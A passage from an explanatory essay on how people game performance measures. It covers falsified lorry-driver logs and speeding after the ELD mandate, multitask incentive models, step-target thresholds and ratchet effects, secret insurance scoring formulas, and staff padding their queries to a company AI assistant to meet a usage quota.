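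Some of the difference may come from tired drivers who should have been asleep, and some from selection, because a company that tolerates false logs may also neglect its brakes. The study cannot separate the two, but both are a problem for anyone who relies on the logs. Frankel and Kartik suggested that people who manipulate a measure may also cut corners elsewhere, and the trucking figures fit that pattern. If the pattern holds, the false records come disproportionately from the companies that inspectors most need to find.

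### How common it is

Most published numbers on falsification count only people who were caught. If a bank dismisses 12 people for faking activity, it may have had 12 fakers and caught them all, or had 1,200 and caught one in a hundred. Nobody can tell which without knowing the chance of detection. A rise in dismissals could likewise come from more cheating or from better detection software.

Other claims come from companies with something to sell. The 2022 reports of booming mouse mover sales relied on vendors of the devices. *The Validation Myth*, a blog post by the wellness programme company HES, claims that larger rewards bring more cheating. This is plausible and agrees with the economics, but the post contains no data and recommends smaller prizes and less checking, a kind of programme HES could supply.

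Viranna, defending Vitality's new rules, told htxt.africa that most members were honest but that the abuse of inaccurate data was higher than ever. He gave no figures for either claim, and an insurer has reasons to make both, since customers dislike being called cheats and a rule change needs a justification.

The Coimbatore trial avoided these problems by choosing whom to audit at random and by following people who had no money at stake. Other payers could copy both steps. An insurer could ask a random sample of customers to wear a second, sealed tracker for a week, and an employer could compare activity scores with finished work for a random sample of staff. People who know about the check may cheat less during it, so the result would probably understate the amount of cheating, but it would still be more informative than a count of dismissals.

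## Doing more of what is measured and less of what is not

Effort displacement means doing more of what is measured and less of what matters but is not measured. For example, a lorry driver may keep an accurate log and stop when the law requires, but drive faster to make up the lost miles. This differs from editing the log, which creates a false record.

An audit can expose falsification because the record doesn't match what happened. In effort displacement the record is true, so a more accurate sensor of the same kind would not reveal a problem. Schools provide examples of both. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test, so their marks did not come from learning. If a teacher instead drops essay writing to practise the arithmetic on the test, the pupils do get better at arithmetic,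 but they may leave school less well educated.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Holmstrom and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay for a job with several parts when it can measure only some of them. Performance pay makes people work harder, but it also steers their attention towards the parts that earn them money.

An invented example shows the effect. A helpdesk employee does x units of work on customers' tickets, which software counts, and y units of helping colleagues, which nobody counts. The burden of the work to her, in pounds, is:

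(x² + y² + xy)/3 − 10(x + y)

The squared terms work as in the small model of gaming. The xy term makes each task harder the more she does of the other, because both use the same attention. The last part is her satisfaction from working, so she does some of both tasks even on a fixed salary.

If the employer adds a bonus of w pounds per unit of ticket work, she does best by choosing:

x = 10 + 2w and y = 10 − w

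Each extra pound of bonus therefore adds two units of ticket work and removes one unit of help. A bonus of w also adds w² to her burden. The bonus cancels out, as before, so the surplus is the value of both kinds of work minus w². The table gives the surplus when a unit of ticket work is worth £10 and a unit of help is worth £4, £16 or £24.

| Bonus per unit | Ticket work | Help | Surplus, help worth £4 | Surplus, help worth £16 | Surplus, help worth £24 |
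|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10 | 10 | £140 | £260 | £340 |
| £2 | 14 | 8 | £168 | £264 | £328 |
| £5 | 20 | 5 | £195 | £255 | £295 |
| £8 | 26 | 2 | £204 | £228 | £244 |
| £10 | 30 | 0 | £200 | £200 | £200 |

When help is worth £16, the best bonus is only £2. If the employer pays the full £10, ticket work triples on its dashboard, but the surplus is £60 lower than with no bonus. When help is worth £24, every bonus in the table lowers the surplus.

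Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best bonus. If the measure is free of random error, or the worker doesn't mind risk, it comes to this:

best bonus = value of a measured unit − value of an unmeasured unit × units of unmeasured work lost per extra measured unit

In the example, each extra unit of ticket work reduces help by half a unit, so the best bonus is £10 minus half the value of a unit of help. If ticket work instead made it easier to help colleagues, so that each extra unit added half a unit of help, the best bonus would be £10 plus half that value. With help worth £16 a unit, that is £18, more than the £10 a unit of ticket work is worth in itself.

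When an hour spent on one task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the other, any bonus draws all of the worker's attention to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why people who hire a builder to remodel their home seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. The homeowner can measure lateness but not courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract of this type is a fixed price with no bonus.

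The argument for weak incentives depends on the unmeasured work being valuable, hard to measure and in competition with the measured work. People must also be willing to do some of it without a bonus. If the helpdesk employee would never help a colleague unless paid to, the employer would lose nothing by rewarding tickets.

Another remedy is to give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that a bonus for one cannot draw attention away from the other. Employers can also check quality as well as quantity, as factories that pay by the piece often do, or restrict what else employees do during working hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that people working from home would need stronger performance pay, which may help explain why employers want activity scores for remote staff.

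Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, which tended to sell through their own employees rather than independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't show how a given worker would respond to a bonus. American trucking provides a more direct test, because a new rule made one part of the job much easier to measure.

### Electronic logs for lorry drivers

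American truck drivers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. They used to record their hours on paper, which made lying easy. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015), a rule from the federal trucking regulator, set standards for electronic logs and made them compulsory for most drivers who had to keep these records. The Department of Transportation expected the electronic logs to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

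Enforcement began lightly on 18 December 2017 and became strict on 1 April 2018, when penalties increased. *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studied the change. According to a University of Arkansas summary, it used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018.

The researchers compared the change at smaller haulage companies with the change at eight large ones, using the same difference-in-differences method as Jin and Vasserman. The eight large companies had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

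Drivers obeyed the hours rules more often. The first row of the table comes from Supply Chain Dive, a trade news site that reported on an early version of the study. The second row comes from the researchers' own account in MHL News, *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, and covers only intentional violations, such as falsifying a log or driving past the daily limit.

| Share of inspections finding a violation of the hours rules | Before | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
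|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Drivers operating a single truck, intentional violations only | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reports that the regulator's own violation figures started lower but also fell by more than half, from 1.19 per cent of inspections in December 2017 to 0.52 per cent in November 2018. Some of the remaining violations may involve tampered logs.

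Meanwhile, citations for unsafe driving rose, especially among the smallest companies. They cover speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, none of which the mandate required the devices to record. After the mandate, single-truck companies had 43 per cent fewer hours violations but 26 per cent more unsafe-driving violations, according to the University of Arkansas. The raw weekly count of unsafe-driving violations rose by 44 per cent for these companies, from 248 to 356, and by 6.5 per cent for large companies.

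Crashes among small companies did not fall and may have risen. Many news outlets reported an 11.6 per cent increase for single-truck companies, but that figure comes from the early version and compares raw weekly counts in 2017 and 2018, which would rise if more such companies were on the road. After adjusting for the number of companies and the volume of freight, the researchers found no improvement relative to large companies, and only some evidence of an increase.

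The absence of a fall in crashes is weaker evidence against the mandate than it may seem. *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (National Academies, 2024) puts fatal and injury crashes involving lorries with trailers at about 55,000 a year. Officials hoped to prevent 1,844 crashes, about 3 per cent of that number, and a study covering less than nine months of the mandate could easily miss a change that small.

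Balthrop acknowledged that crashes are hard to interpret because they also depend on weather, congestion and other drivers. He told Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, that violations are a "less noisy variable". Some critics wanted the researchers to count crashes caused by fatigue instead. That would test whether the logs kept tired drivers off the road, but it would miss any new crashes caused by the shift to speeding.

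### Paid by the mile, limited by the hour

Suppose a driver who is paid by the mile used to falsify her paper log and drive for 12 hours at 60 mph, covering 720 miles. If she now has to stop after 11 hours, she covers 660 miles and loses a twelfth of her pay. To get it back, she would have to average 65.5 mph, and her log would still show a legal day.

Delays make the pressure worse, because the 14-hour clock keeps running while a driver waits. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* follows Lisa and Lee Schmitt, who were hauling eggs from Minnesota to Iowa. They came on duty at nine in the morning, but a repair and slow loading kept them from leaving until two in the afternoon. They still had six hours to drive, had to stop by eleven that night, and had a delivery appointment the next morning. They arrived in time, but a bad traffic jam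 could have kept them from getting there. Before the mandate, they might have falsified the log.

Scott told FreightWaves that some drivers had openly said they would be racing the clock. Drivers' accounts and the rise in citations fit the theory, but neither proves that pay by the mile is responsible. The National Academies committee found no convincing evidence that the method or level of pay affects safety. Almost all long-distance drivers in the United States are paid by the load or the mile, so researchers have few hourly drivers to compare them with. Those few tend to drive regular routes and sleep at home.

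According to the committee's review, the haulage company J.B. Hunt raised drivers' pay by an average of 39 per cent in the 1990s, and the higher pay was associated with about half as many crashes. But the company also began hiring more experienced drivers, so the fall may be due more to who was driving than to any effect of pay on drivers' habits.

The mandate makes roads more dangerous only if the harm from extra speeding exceeds the benefit from extra rest. A federal study of 967 crashes linked driver fatigue with 13 per cent of the lorries involved and driving too fast for the conditions with 23 per cent. Investigators identified these factors by judgement, and one crash could have several, so the figures don't measure how many crashes each factor caused. Fatigue is dangerous, though. *Large trucks*, by the American road-safety institute IIHS, cites research in which drivers who broke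 the hours rules were more likely to have fallen asleep at the wheel.

### Did speeding rise or fall?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite trend. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after strict enforcement began than in the eight months before. Bryan credited telematics systems, which can show managers a truck's speed and which companies often buy together with electronic logs.

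The two analyses compare different months. Bryan's "before" period, August 2017 to March 2018, included more than three months when drivers already had to use the devices. If drivers sped up as soon as the mandate began, his baseline would already include some of the increase. He also compared autumn and winter with spring and summer, whereas Scott and colleagues published counts for the same months of two years.

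Company size could explain some of the disagreement, but not all of it. A manager who can see every truck's speed can tell drivers to slow down, while a driver who owns a single truck has no manager. Speeding could therefore fall at large companies, which run many of the trucks, and rise among single-truck operators. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* likewise describes the mandate as a basis for companies' own surveillance of drivers. However, the early version of Scott and colleagues' study found that speeding rose at companies of every size once enforcement became strict.

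Speed readings from the trucks would settle the matter better than citations, which also depend on where the police are. Researchers would need readings for the same months in 2017 and 2018, split by whether anyone other than the driver could see them. If both explanations are right, speeds should have fallen where a manager was watching and risen where nobody was. For now, the study with a comparison group is the better evidence, because Bryan's analysis, as CCJ reports it, does not break results down by company size.

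Later figures from the regulator give Bryan's account little support. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 per cent in 2018 to 5.07 per cent through 2023, according to FreightWaves. The rise is small, and the pandemic changed traffic and freight in between, so the mandate may not have caused it.

### Later research and policy

Elking (2022) also used a difference-in-differences design, but counted road deaths instead of crashes and citations. The mandate did not reduce deaths and may have increased them. This result is consistent with the earlier study on the outcome that matters most, though deaths are rarer than crashes, so chance affects their count even more.

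Separate evidence suggests that lorry drivers adjust their caution to the risk of being caught. *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023) matched inspections with crashes over two decades. A lorry's accident rate rose by 44.6 per cent immediately after an inspection, when another was unlikely to follow soon. Reckless driving and poor maintenance both contributed. In states with less predictable inspections, the rate rose less and sometimes fell. Liang did not study electronic logs, but the finding makes it more plausible that drivers would respond to the mandate by taking other kinds of risk.

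Scott and colleagues suggested making the hours rules more flexible, so that a driver who loses time at a warehouse has less reason to hurry. The regulator loosened some of the rules in 2020. Cullen (2023), in *FMCSA*, reports that the changes had no significant effect on crash or fatality rates, although electronic logs had only recently been introduced, which made the effect of the rule changes hard to isolate. According to FMCSA's *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), the regulator has since started two pilot programmes to test whether drivers are safer when they have more control over their schedules.

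Another remedy is to limit speeding, which drivers substitute for long hours. American regulators proposed devices to cap lorries' speed but withdrew the plan, arguing that it was dangerous to make lorries travel more slowly than the surrounding traffic. Balthrop had raised a similar concern about motorists stuck behind two slow lorries. A speed cap could therefore shift risk from the lorry driver to frustrated drivers behind, whom the device does not monitor.

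### Delivery deadlines and speed limits

Speed and safety can conflict even without a new sensor. Suppose a dispatcher gives a driver 10 hours to cover 660 miles on roads with a 65 mph limit. Even without stopping, the driver would have to average 66 mph. If the company also pays a bonus for a clean safety record, she cannot both arrive on time and earn the bonus honestly.

Such schedules were common even before the mandate. The National Academies committee reviewed studies estimating that 33 to 43 per cent of drivers carrying produce or refrigerated goods out of Florida would have had to speed to meet their schedules within the legal hours. With a paper log, those drivers could either speed or drive longer than the law allowed. An electronic log makes the extra hours harder to hide but doesn't change the deadline.

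In a 2010 survey, about 15 per cent of long-distance drivers said they often received unrealistic schedules. These drivers were 7.5 times more likely than other drivers to say they often exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph. Some may blame the schedule for a habit they would have anyway, so the true effect of deadlines is probably smaller. Even so, a company that scores drivers on safety should first check whether they can meet its timetable and still score well.

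### When monitoring improves other work

Monitoring one part of a job can also improve the rest. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. It searched till records for suspicious transactions and alerted managers. The restaurants installed it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that didn't have it yet.

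Theft fell, and sales rose by far more than the amount saved on theft. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently rather than from thieves leaving. The software did not score employees on how well they served customers, so if they had simply shifted their effort toward what was scored, we would expect worse service and lower sales.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain the opposite result. An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by making a competing activity less rewarding. A waiter who can no longer steal from the till can still earn larger tips by selling more drinks, so he has more reason to look after his tables. Waiters may also have worked harder because they felt that managers were watching everything. If so, the effect could fade once they learned what the software checked.

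Restaurant workers could recover lost income by serving customers better, but lorry drivers could earn the same money either by working long hours or by driving fast. When the log prevented long hours, driving faster became the easiest way to make up the loss. An employer choosing what to monitor therefore needs to consider how people will try to recover the income they lose.

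## Thresholds, moving baselines and short measuring periods

An employer or insurer can choose a sensible measure and still invite gaming through how it rewards people for their results. In the small model of gaming, every extra point earned the same amount. Real schemes often pay a lump sum for reaching a threshold, which gives people a reason to stop just above it. Others set each person's target from past results, so a good month makes the next target harder to reach. Many measure people for a few weeks and then fix a price for years, so careful behaviour earns nothing once the measuring ends.

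### A fine for sending fewer than 200 queries

The most detailed evidence on thresholds comes from a large Chinese medical-device maker that wanted its staff to use AI. In *When Less Is More* (2026), Gong, Hou and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong analysed the text and time of every query that staff sent to the company's internal AI assistant.

The company opened the assistant to its non-production staff on 1 March 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8 per cent of them had tried it. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all of them, about 5,000 people, to send at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short once would get a formal warning, and anyone who did so repeatedly would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

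Suppose an employee has a real use for 20 queries a month. If she works 170 hours a month, the fine equals about three and a half hours' pay. At half a minute each, the 180 pointless queries she needs to reach 200 take an hour and a half, so she is better off making them. She gains nothing by going past 200. A colleague who has a real use for 250 queries can ignore the rule.

The counts fit this reasoning. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Employees sent about 3 per cent of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, but 7 or 8 per cent on each of the last few days.

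People did not stop at the lowest safe number, though. According to an earlier case study of the company by Gong, Li and Pu, only employees below 180 queries got a warning. Staff may not have known about this margin, or may not have trusted it. Despite the fine, about two-fifths of the staff had never sent a query by the end of June, after three months of the mandate.

Bunching shows that a threshold affects behaviour, but not that the behaviour is useless. Dizon-Ross and Zucker (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy*, paid people in India to reach a daily step target, and participants' step counts also bunched just above it. They had apparently walked the steps, and walking 10,100 steps is still good exercise. To find out how much of the AI use was padding, the Hong Kong researchers had to look at what employees typed.

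### Telling padding from work

Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it was off-task or repeated, meaning that it exactly matched one the same employee had sent earlier that month. To find off-task queries, the researchers gave a language model the text of each query and the employee's position, department and branch. They left out the date and which target applied, so the model could not mark queries down for being sent under the higher target.

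Off-task queries included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish. Three people also classified a random sample of 1,000 queries. The model's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.815, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

By this measure, 31 per cent of queries under the 200 target were repeated or off-task. This is only a rough measure of gaming. It does not count an old query with one word changed as a repeat. The instructions also counted a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so an employee could have entered the names of the company's products one after another and had every query counted as work. On the other hand, some people repeat a question because the first answer was poor, and the person who asked about fish may have wanted the answer.

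### Lowering the target to 100

Employees complained that 200 queries took too long, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people had been asking. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as binding and others as guidance. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 kept the old target for the rest of the year.

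This muddle gave Gong and colleagues a comparison group. Like Jin and Vasserman, they used difference-in-differences, following the same employees month by month and comparing the change in branches that had switched with the change in branches still at 200.

They estimate that the lower target reduced use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30 per cent of the average. About 90 per cent of the fall was in repeated or off-task queries, whose share of all queries dropped from 31 to 18 per cent. The fall in other queries, about 3 a month, could easily be due to chance. Employees still bunched, but at the new target, with 11 per cent of users sending exactly 100 queries.

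The average combines two groups that differ. The middle column covers people who sent between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old target.

| Change in monthly queries | All staff | Staff who had been near 200 | Other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or off-task | −26 | −39 | −13 |
| Work-related and not repeated | −3 | −20 | +14 |
| Total | −29 | −59 | +1 |

People who had been near the threshold also made 20 fewer queries a month that the researchers classed as work. They may have dropped some useful work along with the padding, or those queries may have been padding that looked like work. The second explanation seems more likely for at least some of them, because highly specific queries, such as those about a particular product and customer, rose by 11.5 a month across all staff.

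The branches did not switch at random. Those that switched had averaged 88 queries per employee per month before July, compared with 67 in those that never did. That gap could be chance, and the method compares changes rather than levels, but branches that pass on a memo quickly may differ in other ways too. Use had followed similar trends in both groups before the switch, although only three months of the mandate were available to check this. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the estimated loss of work-related queries grew to almost 9 a month, and the share of the fall that came from repeated or off-task queries dropped to 73 per cent.

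### Higher sales from fewer queries

Gong and colleagues had individual results only for sales staff, just over 500 people in eight branches. After the target fell, their monthly sales rose by 7 per cent compared with those of colleagues whose target was still 200 (plausible range 1 to 14 per cent).

Saved time can hardly explain the 7 per cent gain in sales. Salespeople sent about 28 fewer repeated or off-task queries a month. If each query took a minute, that would save less than half an hour. The researchers also compared months when the same person sent more or fewer of these queries. Based on that comparison, 28 fewer queries would be associated with 0.7 per cent higher sales, a tenth of the estimated gain.

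The rest may come from better use of the assistant, or from calmer month-ends if salespeople had been rushing to finish their queries when they should have been closing deals. Chance may also have inflated the estimate. It is safer to conclude that halving the target did not hurt sales, and probably helped, than to expect a 7 per cent gain elsewhere.

The company may still have been right to set a target. The share of staff who had ever used the assistant rose from 14.8 per cent to 46 per cent in the first month of the mandate. Nobody can tell how many would have started anyway, because the mandate began everywhere at once, but such a sudden jump after a month of little interest is unlikely to be a coincidence. The best target may be below 100 or between 100 and 200.

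### Leaderboards for AI use

In 2026 the press reported that staff at Meta and Amazon were padding their AI use, which both companies ranked on internal leaderboards. The padding became known as "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the fragments of text by which suppliers measure and bill for AI. Both leaderboards have since closed.

An employee at the Chinese company could stop padding at 200, but on a leaderboard the number needed for first place depends on what everyone else does. Two rivals who each pad to stay ahead of the other have no safe place to stop. The employer pays for every pointless request. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reported in July that firms were changing their incentives as they began to feel the costs.

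Such accounts show that padding happens but not how common it is, as Gong and colleagues note. A reporter may find five employees who admit to it without learning whether they are five out of fifty or five out of fifty thousand. A high place on a leaderboard isn't proof of padding, because someone whose AI agents are rewriting a large program may use as many tokens as someone whose agents are doing nothing useful. Closing a leaderboard isn't proof that padding was common either, since a company might do so to save money or avoid embarrassment.

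The Hong Kong study drew on the content of every query from everyone covered by the rule, which journalists did not have. But its 31 per cent figure comes from one company that fined people, and it may not apply where a high place on a list brings only admiration. In that case, most staff may ignore the list while a few compete hard.

### One step target or several

A payer can make a threshold less abrupt by adding others, as Vitality does in Britain with tiers at 7,000, 10,000 and 12,500 steps a day. The table compares these tiers with an invented alternative in which Vitality gives the full 8 points at 10,000 steps.

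| Usual daily steps | Single target of 10,000 | Vitality's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6,000 more steps for 8 points | 3,000 more for 3 points |
| 6,500 | 3,500 more for 8 points | 500 more for 3 points |
| 9,500 | 500 more for 8 points | 500 more for 2 extra points |
| 11,000 | Nothing to gain | 1,500 more for 3 extra points |
| 13,000 | Nothing to gain | Nothing to gain |

A single target gives a strong push to people just below it and little or none to anyone else. Someone at 4,000 steps may decide that 10,000 is hopeless and not try. Tiers give more people a goal within reach, but each goal is worth less. They also reward faking steps at more points along the scale, though a member at 9,500 gains less by shaking the phone for five minutes to reach 10,000.

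In the Indian experiment, Dizon-Ross and Zucker randomly gave some participants a daily target of 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps and paid them 20 rupees for each day they met it. On average, these participants walked 533 to 706 more steps a day, depending on the target, than people who wore a pedometer but earned nothing for walking. The differences between the three targets could be due to chance. But the lowest target worked best for people who had walked little, and the highest worked best for people who already walked a lot.

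Paying a small sum for every step would avoid thresholds, but the payer would also pay for all the steps that people take anyway. In Dizon-Ross and Zucker's model, a well-placed target always gives the payer better value than a flat rate per step. The model doesn't include faked steps, so it doesn't show whether this advantage survives gaming. Even with a target, more than half of the money in an earlier version of the programme rewarded walking that people would have done without it.

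### Why past results make a risky target

The obvious remedy is to base each person's target on how much they usually walk, but anyone who expects the payer to use today's steps to set tomorrow's target then has a reason to walk less today. Economists call this the ratchet effect because each good result raises the next target.

The small model of gaming can show how strong the effect is. Suppose an employer pays £4 for each point above a personal target, and real effort has the same cost as before, so that without a ratchet an employee adds 4 points a year. Now let a fraction r of each year's gain carry over into the next year's target. An extra point earns her £4 this year but costs her r × £4 next year. She therefore acts as if the pay rate were:

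4 × (1 − r)

In her last year there is no later target, so she responds to the full £4. If the employer first measures her for a year without paying for points, to set a baseline, each point she scores that year costs her r × £4 later, so she holds back by 4r points.

| Share of a gain that raises the next target | Unpaid baseline year | Ordinary year | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +4 | +4 |
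| Half | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| All | −4 | 0 | +4 |

If the whole gain carries over into the next baseline, the scheme produces no extra effort until the employee is about to leave. The employer might avoid this by promising never to change the baseline, but that moves the whole problem to the period when the baseline is measured, because employees gain far more from manipulating a baseline that lasts ten years than one that lasts a year.

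When an insurer bases a discount on a few months of monitored driving, the driver has a reason to look as safe as possible during those months. An employee whose step count will be used to set a personal target has the opposite incentive, to look less active than usual. Both records can be accurate and still misrepresent how the person normally behaves.

### Did walkers hold back?

Dizon-Ross and Zucker tested this directly in their experiment with 6,882 adults in Coimbatore who had, or were at high risk of, diabetes or high blood pressure. Everyone wore a pedometer for about six days before the rewards began. Most participants did not know then how the researchers would set their targets. But surveyors told one group of 990 people in advance that the baseline would decide whether they had to walk 10,000, 12,000 or 14,000 steps a day. Meeting any of the three targets earned the same 20 rupees.

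Someone who normally walked 11,000 steps a day could hold back to get the lowest target, then collect 20 rupees a day for 28 days, or 560 rupees, by walking as usual. That is about a tenth of the average monthly income per person in the participants' households. With the highest target, the same person would have to walk an extra 3,000 steps every day to earn the same amount.

People in this group did not lower their baseline steps. If anything, they walked slightly more than the others and so got slightly harder targets. The researchers suggest that walking less was itself a burden, which makes sense for people who walk to work or to the shops. Leaving the pedometer at home for a day would have achieved little, because the researchers ignored any day with fewer than 200 steps.

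Some people also seem to like a hard target. In another set of choices, all three targets paid 20 rupees, yet a third of participants chose 12,000 or 14,000 steps, although 90 per cent understood that they could get the same money for less walking. Some may have been proud of a high target, and others may have wanted a commitment that would get them out of the house.

This is good evidence against assuming that everybody games a baseline, but weaker evidence about the ratchet effect at work or in insurance, where targets change repeatedly and people have time to learn from each other. The participants faced one baseline, in a new programme, after surveyors had asked them to walk as usual. Dizon-Ross and Zucker warn that manipulation might grow if the scheme became widespread and people shared advice on beating it.

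### Letting people choose their own target

A payer can also personalise targets without measuring a baseline. In the main version of the experiment, participants chose from a menu.

| Daily target | Payment per day |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 16 rupees |
| 12,000 steps | 18 rupees |
| 14,000 steps | 20 rupees |

A frequent walker who pretends to be inactive and picks the easy target gives up 4 rupees a day, while someone who rarely walks gains nothing by choosing 14,000 and missing it. People's choices matched these incentives fairly well. About 80 per cent of the least active fifth chose the lowest target, compared with 20 per cent of the most active fifth.

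People who chose from the menu walked 414 more steps a day than people assigned a 12,000-step target, who walked 533 more than people who earned nothing for walking. The menu therefore increased the programme's effect by almost 80 per cent, with no clear increase in payments. Dizon-Ross and Zucker report the same figure in the abstract of their 2025 version.

The exact percentage is uncertain because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The 533 steps could be due to chance, as the unpaid group had only about 200 people. Dizon-Ross and Zucker had also planned to combine the menu group with a second group, who chose from the same menu after hearing which target the researchers recommended. That second group walked only 80 steps more than people assigned to 12,000, so the combined result would have been smaller. They left the second group out of the main comparison because the advice had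 made some of the more active people less likely to choose the recommended target.

For a payer worried about gaming, the menu's main attraction is that it has no baseline to manipulate. It doesn't prevent false steps, so someone with a machine that rocks the phone would choose 14,000 steps.

### Good behaviour for a limited time

A short measuring period concentrates the reward for good behaviour in that period. Suppose an insurer monitors a driver for one month, then takes £1 a month off her premium for each point she scored, for a year. Each point saves her £12, but driving carefully after that month doesn't lower her premium further. With the effort costs used earlier, she adds 12 points of real effort while the device is in the car and none after it is removed.

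If the insurer instead scored her every month and paid £1 a point each time, she would add one point in each of the twelve months. The total extra care is the same, but effort gets harder the more she does at once, so the burden on her is £6 with monthly scoring and £72 under the short scheme. The short scheme also produces a worse forecast, because it sets a year's premium from a score 12 points above her usual driving.

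Gaming grows in the same way. Few people would circle the block every evening for a year to dilute their hard braking, but many might do it for a month if the discount lasted for years. Insurers still have a reason to keep monitoring short, because customers dislike it. Jin and Vasserman found that claims rose once the device was gone, which is roughly what this reasoning predicts.

Changes in behaviour can last after the programme that produced them ends. In STEP UP, a randomised trial with overweight and obese American adults, researchers turned daily step goals into a game for 24 weeks and then kept counting steps for another 12. Participants who competed with each other walked 920 more steps a day than the control group during the game and 569 more afterwards, about 62 per cent of the original gain. Two other versions of the game, which relied on teamwork or on encouragement from a friend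 or relative, left no clear gain once they ended.

Walking may be easier to turn into a habit than careful driving, because a person who finds a pleasant route home can enjoy it every day. Money may matter too. The insurer's customers were working for a lower premium and lost that incentive when they returned the device, while the walkers had been playing mainly for points and pride. But the walkers' trackers kept recording after the game ended, so some walkers may have kept going because they could still see their step counts or knew the researchers could.

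## Secret rules, retraining and scores that allow for gaming

Most large car insurers do not disclose how heavily their formulas weigh each behaviour. Secrecy is the simplest defence against gaming, though insurers may have other reasons for it. Whoever sets the formula can also refit it as people adapt, or predict how people will respond and choose a formula that will still work when they do.

### The case for hiding the formula

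The argument for secrecy is that people can set out to game a measure only if they know it affects their score. They can learn this from a published formula, so a payer who hides the formula should face less gaming. A study of Colombia, which Björkegren and colleagues cite, offers some evidence for this. Local officials there learned the rule that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget.

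Secrecy can also discourage people who have a rough idea of the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) point out in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that uncertainty makes gaming risky. A driver who spends an evening practising gentle stops may find that the insurer hardly counts them. If she dislikes risk, she will put in less effort than she would for a guaranteed reward equal to the average of the uncertain one.

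Secrecy has a weakness, because people can work out part of a formula without seeing it. In Indonesia, according to the 2020 version of the same work, adding a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. They could guess from the question what the government was looking for.

People can also experiment. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who studied an African phone lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

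Drivers can experiment easily if an insurer's app shows them a new score every day. Suppose one hard brake takes 3 points off a driver's daily score, which also varies by about 5 points for other reasons. She would need about 22 days with a hard brake and 22 without to be fairly sure of the effect. Forty-four similar drivers who pooled their results online could find it in a day if half of them braked hard.

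Secrecy therefore works better against casual gamers than determined ones. The payer may also keep trusting a formula without knowing that customers have worked it out.

Hiding the formula also has a disadvantage for honest people. A driver whose score falls from 85 to 78 without explanation can't tell whether to brake earlier, slow down or stop driving at night. That may not matter to an insurer that only wants to forecast claims, but one that wants safer driving loses part of the benefit. The insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study told drivers which behaviours it scored but not the formula, and claims still fell.

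The law may also require some disclosure. Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's data protection regulation entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems, as Björkegren and colleagues note. Tang, Ho and Liu, in *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, describe how this right conflicts with preventing gaming, since openness makes gaming easier. An insurer might satisfy the law by naming the main behaviours without giving their weights. But the more an explanation helps drivers improve, the easier it makes the score to game.

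### Refitting the formula every year

Retraining means refitting the scoring rule to data that people produced under the previous rule. It can correct for some gaming. If drivers learn to brake gently while reading messages, gentle braking will predict claims less well in the new data, and the new rule will give it less weight. But people then respond to the new rule as well.

Suppose a life insurer wants to give a discount to the most active fifth of its members. Each year it looks up how many daily steps it took to be in the top fifth the year before, and makes that number the new target. With no target, the top fifth starts at 10,000 steps. Each extra 1,000 steps in the target raises the next year's cut-off by ε thousand, because some members walk more and others shake their phones. If θ(t) is the target in year t, in thousands of steps, then:

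θ(t+1) = 10 + ε·θ(t)

| Year | Target if ε = 0.5 | Target if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 17,500 | 36,400 |
| 4 | 18,750 | 53,680 |
| 5 | 19,375 | 74,416 |
| Later | Settles at 20,000 | Keeps rising |

When ε is 0.5, the distance from 20,000 halves every year. When ε is 1.2, each rise in the target causes a larger one the next year. By year five, a member would need to run a phone-rocking machine for about eleven hours a day.

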